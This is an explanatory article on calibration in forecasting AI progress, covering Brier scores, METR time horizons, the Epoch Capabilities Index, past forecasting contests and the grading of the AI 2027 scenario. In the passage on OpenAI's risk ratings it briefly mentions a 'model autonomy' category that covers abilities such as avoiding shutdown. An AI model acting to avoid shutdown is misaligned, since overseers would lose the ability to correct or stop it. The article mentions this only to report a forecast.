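# Calibration about the pace of AI progress, and how to update on large AI infrastructure announcements

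## What it means to be calibrated about AI progress

A person is calibrated if the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In forecasting the pace of AI progress, the practical difficulty is how to update on news about investment. In January 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and several partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres. Someone who heard this might reasonably wonder whether to expect faster progress than they had before.

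It is hard for people to judge how much an AI infrastructure announcement should change their expectations if they can't say what they expected the day before. A loose sense that AI is moving "fast", or "slower than the hype", is compatible with almost anything that happens next. To be testable, a forecast needs a quantity, a date and a probability. Once the outcomes of a few dozen such forecasts are known, people can check whether the events they predicted happened about as often as their probabilities implied.

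### Accuracy, bias and the width of a range

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens, and a person can be calibrated without being very accurate. For example, someone who knows that about half the questions of a certain kind end in Yes can answer 50% to all of them. Their probabilities will match the frequencies but won't help anyone predict which questions will end in Yes.

Forecasts about AI often include a median, which the outcome should exceed half the time, and a range around it, such as an 80% range. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as expecting slower progress than occurs. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges, which should be about 80% for 80% ranges.

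Suppose Ruth and Tom each forecast ten test scores a year ahead. Ruth's medians typically miss by about eight points, but five are too high and five are too low, so her errors cancel out. Her 80% ranges extend only four points either side of her medians and contain just two of the ten scores. Tom's medians also typically miss by about eight points, but they are always too low. His 80% ranges extend twelve points either side and contain eight of the ten scores.

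Tom's coverage looks fine, but none of the outcomes fell below his medians, when about half should have. He is biased, so he should shift his medians and ranges up without changing the widths of the ranges. Ruth is unbiased but far too confident, so she should keep her medians and make her ranges about three times as wide. This difference matters for anyone who has been surprised by AI several times and concludes that they should expect more progress. That conclusion is right for Tom, but it would make Ruth's medians worse, even though she has been surprised more often than he has.

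It can be hard to tell which fault a real forecaster needs to correct. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisited her 14 January forecast of how long a software task the best AI could complete by the end of the year. Her median was a task that takes a human engineer 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time could manage about five hours. Within weeks METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do (and where Cotra now works), estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she called her forecast much too conservative. One such surprise is consistent with either fault. The "again" in her title is better evidence of bias, because it suggests she has repeatedly missed in the same direction. Still, the 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3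 to 66 hours, wider than her range of 15 to 40, so the estimate that prompted her to reconsider was itself very uncertain.

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

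Two questions from a survey will do as an example. The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast developments in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, later went through the results with it. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the cybersecurity risk from its models from low to medium. Another was whether it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. The median respondent gave 60% and 30%, and both happened:

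(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

(1 − 0.3)² = 0.49

Brier score = (0.16 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.325

That is worse than the score for saying 50% both times. But if OpenAI had left the second rating where it was, the second term would have been 0.3² = 0.09 and the score 0.125, which is quite good. Because a single event can move the forecaster from much better than constant 50% forecasts to much worse, two questions can't show whether anyone is calibrated. One Yes doesn't refute a forecast of 30% either. Showing that someone's 30% forecasts are miscalibrated takes many such forecasts, with far more or far fewer than three in ten coming true.

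A third question in the same group, about the risk from AI persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped the category. Forecasters say a question is resolved when a rule fixed in advance settles its answer, and an unresolved question doesn't count toward anyone's record.

### What "the pace" can refer to

People who disagree about how fast AI is moving are often talking about different quantities. There are at least five in common use.

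The simplest measure of AI progress is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% when the AI Digest opened its survey to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, so progress on any one benchmark must eventually flatten, even if the models keep improving.

Time horizon avoids the ceiling by measuring the difficulty of tasks in human time. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the successful times. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It doesn't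 measure how long the AI itself works, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model does any two-hour job half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and succeeded inconsistently on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates, which rely on models released since 2024, put the doubling time at about four months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 and the faster one by eight. From Cotra's starting point of five hours, the horizon would reach about 16 hours after a year at the slower rate and 40 hours, the top of her range, at the faster one. Much of her uncertainty was about which of the two trends progress was following.

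The newest work supports the estimated growth rate of AI time horizons more strongly than the estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR already treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set it was using this summer. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

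A third sense of "pace" is the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. It is less clear whether progress sped up in all areas, because the metrics on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train models intensively.

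ECI rises linearly while time horizon rises exponentially, even though both describe largely the same models. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the measure. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, in the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. If he is right, and it is hard to see how he could be wrong about the present measures, forecasters have to state which measure they are using.

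Progress can also be measured by revenue and use, which is closer to what an investor or an employer means by progress. Companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 4.8 times over that year.

The last sense is the date of human-level AI, which many people have in mind when they say progress is ahead of or behind schedule. Forecasts of this date vary enormously with the wording of the question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from one survey of experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation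 of labour. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to check calibration, so a person's forecast can go unscored for decades.

### Right on one, wrong on another

The people who answered the AI Digest survey forecast some parts of AI progress much better than others over the same twelve months. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the result, and they came close on most of the other benchmarks too. They expected the three companies' combined run rate to be $16 billion, about half the actual figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. It would be odd to call them calibrated or uncalibrated about "AI progress" without saying which part.

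Test scores can also diverge from performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that task horizons inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which tracks how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks on their own, supports part of this. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. The 50% horizon on that work would therefore be a few hours at most, whereas METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on its own tests in February.

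Naam's claim about growth is more doubtful. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. In October they did better on these tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at this fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam looks at the length of task agents can complete with 80% success, which he finds grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he criticises predicted. Both can be true if agents are improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones. However, OpenAI estimates its agents' success rates itself, and the mix of tasks its researchers delegate may have changed.

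### Whether the pace is changing now

All the trends above are based on past data, and in November 2026 two pieces of evidence suggested that they may already be out of date. On the 9th Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI, up from the previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the trend for reasoning models, but that it is one data point. At 14 points a year, the June record of about 162.5 would have risen to about 168 by November, so the model arrived roughly five months early.

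The other piece is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. The news site Infobae gives the main figures in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

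Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks too much is missing and Cotra asking for far more concrete evidence. METR says the index may exaggerate the improvement, since it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The two findings also aren't independent, because both concern Anthropic's models. The measured trend for the field as a whole is still 14 to 15 ECI points a year, but a range for 2027 that excluded something like double that would be too narrow.

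### Dollars, gigawatts and compute

None of the five quantities is measured in dollars of investment, so you can't use a figure like $500 billion directly to update a belief about any of them. The steps in between involve capital expenditure, gigawatts and compute. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Builders measure a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, or the number of operations used for a particular job.

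Even at the last step, from compute to capability, the two growth rates have not moved together. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Over the same period, the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled. A lag between installing chips and releasing the models trained on them could explain some of the difference, but anyone who forecast AI progress from hardware growth alone would have wrongly expected a slowdown in 2024.

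## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Most numerical forecasts of AI progress made in 2021 and 2022 were too low, some by a huge margin. Forecasts for 2025 came much closer on test scores but were still far too low on revenue, and the best-known detailed scenario of fast progress predicted faster progress than occurred. Forecasters can at least partly identify the causes of most of these errors, and a few of the errors would have been easy to avoid.

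### Maths problems and exams, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Entrants forecast the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The entrants came through Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

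The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system reached about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) shows in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. For 2025 they had forecast a MATH score just over 50%, and AI reached about that score three years early. Steinhardt had been surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, since he thought most people would score lower than that.

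Timing made the 2022 forecast look worse than it might have. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A single resolution can depend heavily on luck, but the miss is still informative because almost none of the entrants thought a score like Minerva's was possible so soon.

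Neither the forecasting software nor a lack of skill seems to fully explain the miss. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range entrants could give. Eli Lifland, an entrant who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, complained about the limit, but he thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, around $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on the ranges. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

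A reader's comment under Steinhardt's post gives a better explanation. Few people had tried to build systems for MATH when the contest opened, so the low scores were weak evidence that the benchmark was hard. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked up a few such cases would have given a sudden jump on MATH a reasonable probability.

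Steinhardt joined the second round himself, publishing forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. The best scores that June were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the MATH result was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so his forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better than he did. Hypermind's entrants did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated a combination of two existing systems could already have reached.

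Two questions are too few to support the conclusion Sarma and colleagues draw from the contest, that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. There is a better case that Hypermind's entrants were biased on MMLU, since their forecasts missed by a wide margin in the same direction two years in a row.

Some of the progress that looked surprising was also already known to a few people. In a comment under Steinhardt's second post, one participant says he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's record-setting result many months before the public did.

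### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics. The participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

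By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. QuALITY, the one new benchmark among them, tests whether a model understands long texts.

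| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of the four results was unlikely, and the superforecasters gave them much lower probabilities than the experts did. The results are far from independent. Better language models improve performance on all four questions, so a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would miss all of them. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities, about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If they were as closely linked as possible, it would equal the chance of the least likely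 one, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Each group's implied probability is somewhere between these extremes, and the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The superforecasters partly relied on old information. In the first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva scored the summer they made the forecasts. According to Steinhardt, they hadn't foreseen Minerva, and some of the experts may have done better because they heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, but these were still too low. At least one participant had cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning against underestimating progress, so knowing about an earlier underestimate wasn't enough to correct for it.

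Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant, whereas members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the number of questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting little change works well on such questions, and it's plausible that superforecasters carried that habit over to AI, where it made their forecasts less accurate.

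Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer for AI but further off for climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect specialists' optimism about their own field, as well as better knowledge of it.

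The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the risks they assigned to various catastrophes by 2100. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

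### Forecasts for 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey made forecasts for the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best scores on several of the benchmarks, so some respondents based their forecasts on much lower scores than others did. The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's review of the results.

| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
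|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60, or 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
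| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI identifies two mistakes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their answers. Some said the tasks were hard but did not consider how quickly scores on other benchmarks had been rising. Others were predicting corporate behaviour rather than AI progress. They expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies published them.

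On SWE-bench Verified the respondents made the opposite error and forecast too high a score, 88%. They argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores climb quickly on the steep part of the S-shaped curve that benchmarks tend to follow. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were basically right and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up higher. But a score that starts at 72% is probably past the steepest part of the curve, and each extra point is harder to get because the remaining problems are the ones earlier models failed. Between them, the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than the whole group to reach 88%.

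The median FrontierMath forecast almost matched the result, but it combines two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. Those who answered before o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it. Epoch AI's reviewer overestimated the score by even more. In May 2025 he expected it to clear 50% easily by the end of the year, and he thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he made too much of o3's jump from 2% to about 24%. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, and Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave a best score of about 19%.

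Two of the benchmark outcomes in the table are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from running Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested rival models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI also revised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

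The revenue forecast was the largest error, and about half of it came from a stale baseline. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of 2024 the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times from the number in the survey. The same growth from the correct starting point gives:

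$6.4 billion × 3.4 ≈ $22 billion

The rest of the gap, from $22 billion to $30.4 billion, came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts knew that growth was exponential but assumed revenue would only double or triple. They were also overconfident, since only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome.

Besides the cybersecurity and weapons questions, the survey asked whether OpenAI's risk rating for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown, would rise from low to medium. The median respondent gave this a 65% chance, and it happened. Together with the earlier forecasts of 60% and 30%, this gives a Brier score of 0.26 over three questions, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the 30% forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.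 Under OpenAI's rules, a model could reach the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by meaningfully helping someone with basic training create a known one. Respondents were right that the first was hard, but they wrongly thought the second was too.

Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem. Some expected AI's effects on jobs to cause a sudden rise, which hadn't come by the end of the year. Others may just have picked a round number.

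### Who answered the survey

The AI Digest recruited its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The respondents already expected fast progress and cared enough to fill in a long questionnaire, so their good forecasts of benchmark results don't show that AI researchers in general, let alone the public, would have done as well.

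A group's median forecast also tends to be more accurate than its members' individual forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median improved on individual forecasters' accuracy by about one standard deviation. A reader forecasting alone will probably do worse than the AI Digest median.

In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI, reasons that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, so "naively" the world is on track for it in 2030. But respondents who expected it after 2030 did as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner. They scored slightly higher, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level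 AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected it in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether benchmarks track progress towards it.

### A straight line to 2030

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. As the institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the rules count the best score on any quarter's set of problems, so the outcome for 2026 can't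 be below 33%.

The forecast was almost a straight line. The best models at the time had solved one problem in 15, or about 7%, and the median expert expected a gain of seven points in the first year and then roughly five points a year. Scores on most benchmarks rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple model of such a curve assumes that the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) grow by the same factor each year. Going from 7% to 14% in a year multiplies the odds by about 2.3. If that had continued, the score would have passed 33% before 2029 and reached about 80% by the end of 2030. The panel's short-run forecast was therefore hard to reconcile with its long-run one, unless the experts expected the problems to get much harder or progress to slow sharply. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel did expect at least 60% by 2030.

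However, the jump is easy to over-interpret. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the 33% was five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 58%. The experts clearly mispredicted the score, but it is less clear that they misjudged how good the models are.

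Extending a past trend does give accurate forecasts on some measures. On ForecastBench, where AI systems and superforecasters answer the same forecasting questions, the institute found that the AI systems' scores were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, it extended this trend and estimated that AI systems would match superforecasters in about a year. In 2026 it announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The scores had been improving steadily and the gap was small, so the forecast needed only one more year of the same trend. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts were forecasting five years of progress from a score near zero, with little past trend to extend.

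### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The group included many numbers so that readers could check the scenario. In February 2026 it graded its own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress on the measurable parts was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

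The biggest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 forecast faster progress than almost anyone else did, and its revenue forecast was close, while the AI Digest respondents' was off by a factor of two.

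The 65% figure is an average over categories. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower number because they are mainly uncertain about how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and compute figures are weak evidence about that. The difference matters to readers interested in investment because in 2025 the supply of computing power kept up with an aggressive scenario better than capabilities did.

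The time horizon result depends on which version of the forecast it is compared with. On METR's measure at 80% success, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central version of the forecasting model. Its pace was only 0.66 times that shown in the originally published graph, but that graph contained an error that made the predicted curve too steep.

Another forecast got a low grade because the authors overestimated how much AI tools were speeding up AI research in early 2025. They hadn't seen METR's randomised trial, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. By the end of 2025, they thought the speed-up was about as large as they had believed it was at the start of the year. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project says this "arguably" makes the grade unfairly harsh, since tools did improve over the year. Without rechecking the baseline,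 readers could mistake this kind of error for an error in the predicted trend.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, when the group began writing. It should not be treated as the whole group's median. A scenario with that much detail is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and the group accepted this in return for having specific claims to check. The scenario was too fast, but this is better evidence about Kokotajlo's early view than about the whole group's calibration.

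If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's rate, AI research would accelerate sharply between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect growth in compute and staff to slow, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Within two months of the grading, though, their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. After moving their dates later throughout 2025, they moved some of them earlier.

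### Forecasts for 2026 so far

The AI Digest ran its survey again and closed it on 25 January 2026. Its questions cover all of 2026, so there is no final score yet. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has already checked some of her own forecasts for the year. Besides making the time horizon forecast that she soon judged too conservative, she chose five areas in January and named two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where she publishes her forecasts, reports how they stood on 13 August.

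She counted two of the easier tasks as done. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game at roughly the level of a ten-year-old, and several had got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A third, making a simple visual novel of low commercial quality, was probably within reach. She was unsure whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party, but a coherent four-minute film looked likely by December. None of the harder tasks was clearly done. AI hadn't planned a wedding, for example. The closest to done was writing a paper publishable in a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI systems had proved new results, but critics doubted that they could write the paper.

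Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She may be right about the timing, but this isn't yet evidence that her probabilities were wrong. If she is calibrated, about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones should be done by the end of December. That is consistent with AI having done two or three of the easier tasks, and perhaps one of the harder ones, by August. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks makes them easier than average for AI, and used two AI models to help decide which ones counted.

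### Does everyone underestimate AI?

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". The word "often" is fair, but the common claim that everyone always underestimates AI is false. Steinhardt's entrants overestimated progress on one of their four benchmarks, which tested whether image-recognition systems could resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The AI Digest respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and those who had seen o3 also did so on FrontierMath. *AI 2027* overestimated most of the quantities that were measured.

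The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its yearly predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so we can't tell whether they were calibrated. But predictions in annual lists like this usually say that something will happen, so a wrong one usually means it didn't happen in time.

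Part of the impression that everyone underestimates AI comes from the wording of forecasting questions. Most are about the best score to date, which normally can't fall. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most about six points, but it could be too low by 87. The largest misses on new benchmarks will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even if forecasters are too high as often as too low. Forecasts for a new benchmark should allow for a long upper tail, which is a different correction from raising the median.

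It is hard to say whether forecasters have learned from their early mistakes. The medians for 2025 were much better than those for 2022, but they came from different people. The respondents in 2025 had chosen to take part and already expected rapid progress, and nobody asked the 2022 participants the same kind of questions again. One year of questions is also a small sample, however many questions there are, because a single breakthrough or a slow year affects most of them together.

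A general upward correction would have improved only two of the seven AI Digest survey forecasts for 2025. Suppose someone had read about the failures of 2022 and doubled every increase the respondents predicted, measured from the scores after o3 where the survey gave them. The Cybench forecast would have been 89%, much closer to the actual 82%, and the revenue forecast would also have been much better, at about $27 billion. The other five forecasts would have got worse. FrontierMath would have gone from almost exactly right to 15 points too high, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have been 104%.

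## What experts and the public expect now

Most AI experts expect AI to change society a great deal by 2040, but they expect human-level AI much later than the heads of AI companies do. The public expects even slower progress on most questions. The dates people give depend heavily on the exact question, and some of the most striking forecasts can't be checked for decades.

### Who is on the panel

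The best source on current expectations is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people about once a month and repeats some questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

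The institute wanted to survey experts whom a policymaker might plausibly consult, such as much-cited researchers, leading economists, contributors to well-known AI models and staff at think tanks. Roughly 7% of the about 4,000 people on its lists took part. These respondents differed from the target group in some ways. For example, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken the risks of advanced AI seriously, compared with 14% of the target group. Only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18%. The institute weights the answers to correct for these and other differences, such as age and experience, and gives each of the four fields equal weight. The weighting barely changes the main results, which is reassuring, but it can't correct for things nobody measured, such as how exciting a person finds AI.

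The public sample isn't random. The institute first invited about 2,600 people who had stayed with its earlier research projects, some of which took several weeks, on an online survey platform. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, because too few had joined. It weights the answers to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. People who volunteer for weeks of forecasting may still follow the news more closely than others of the same age and income, so LEAP's public sample may know more about AI than the public does.

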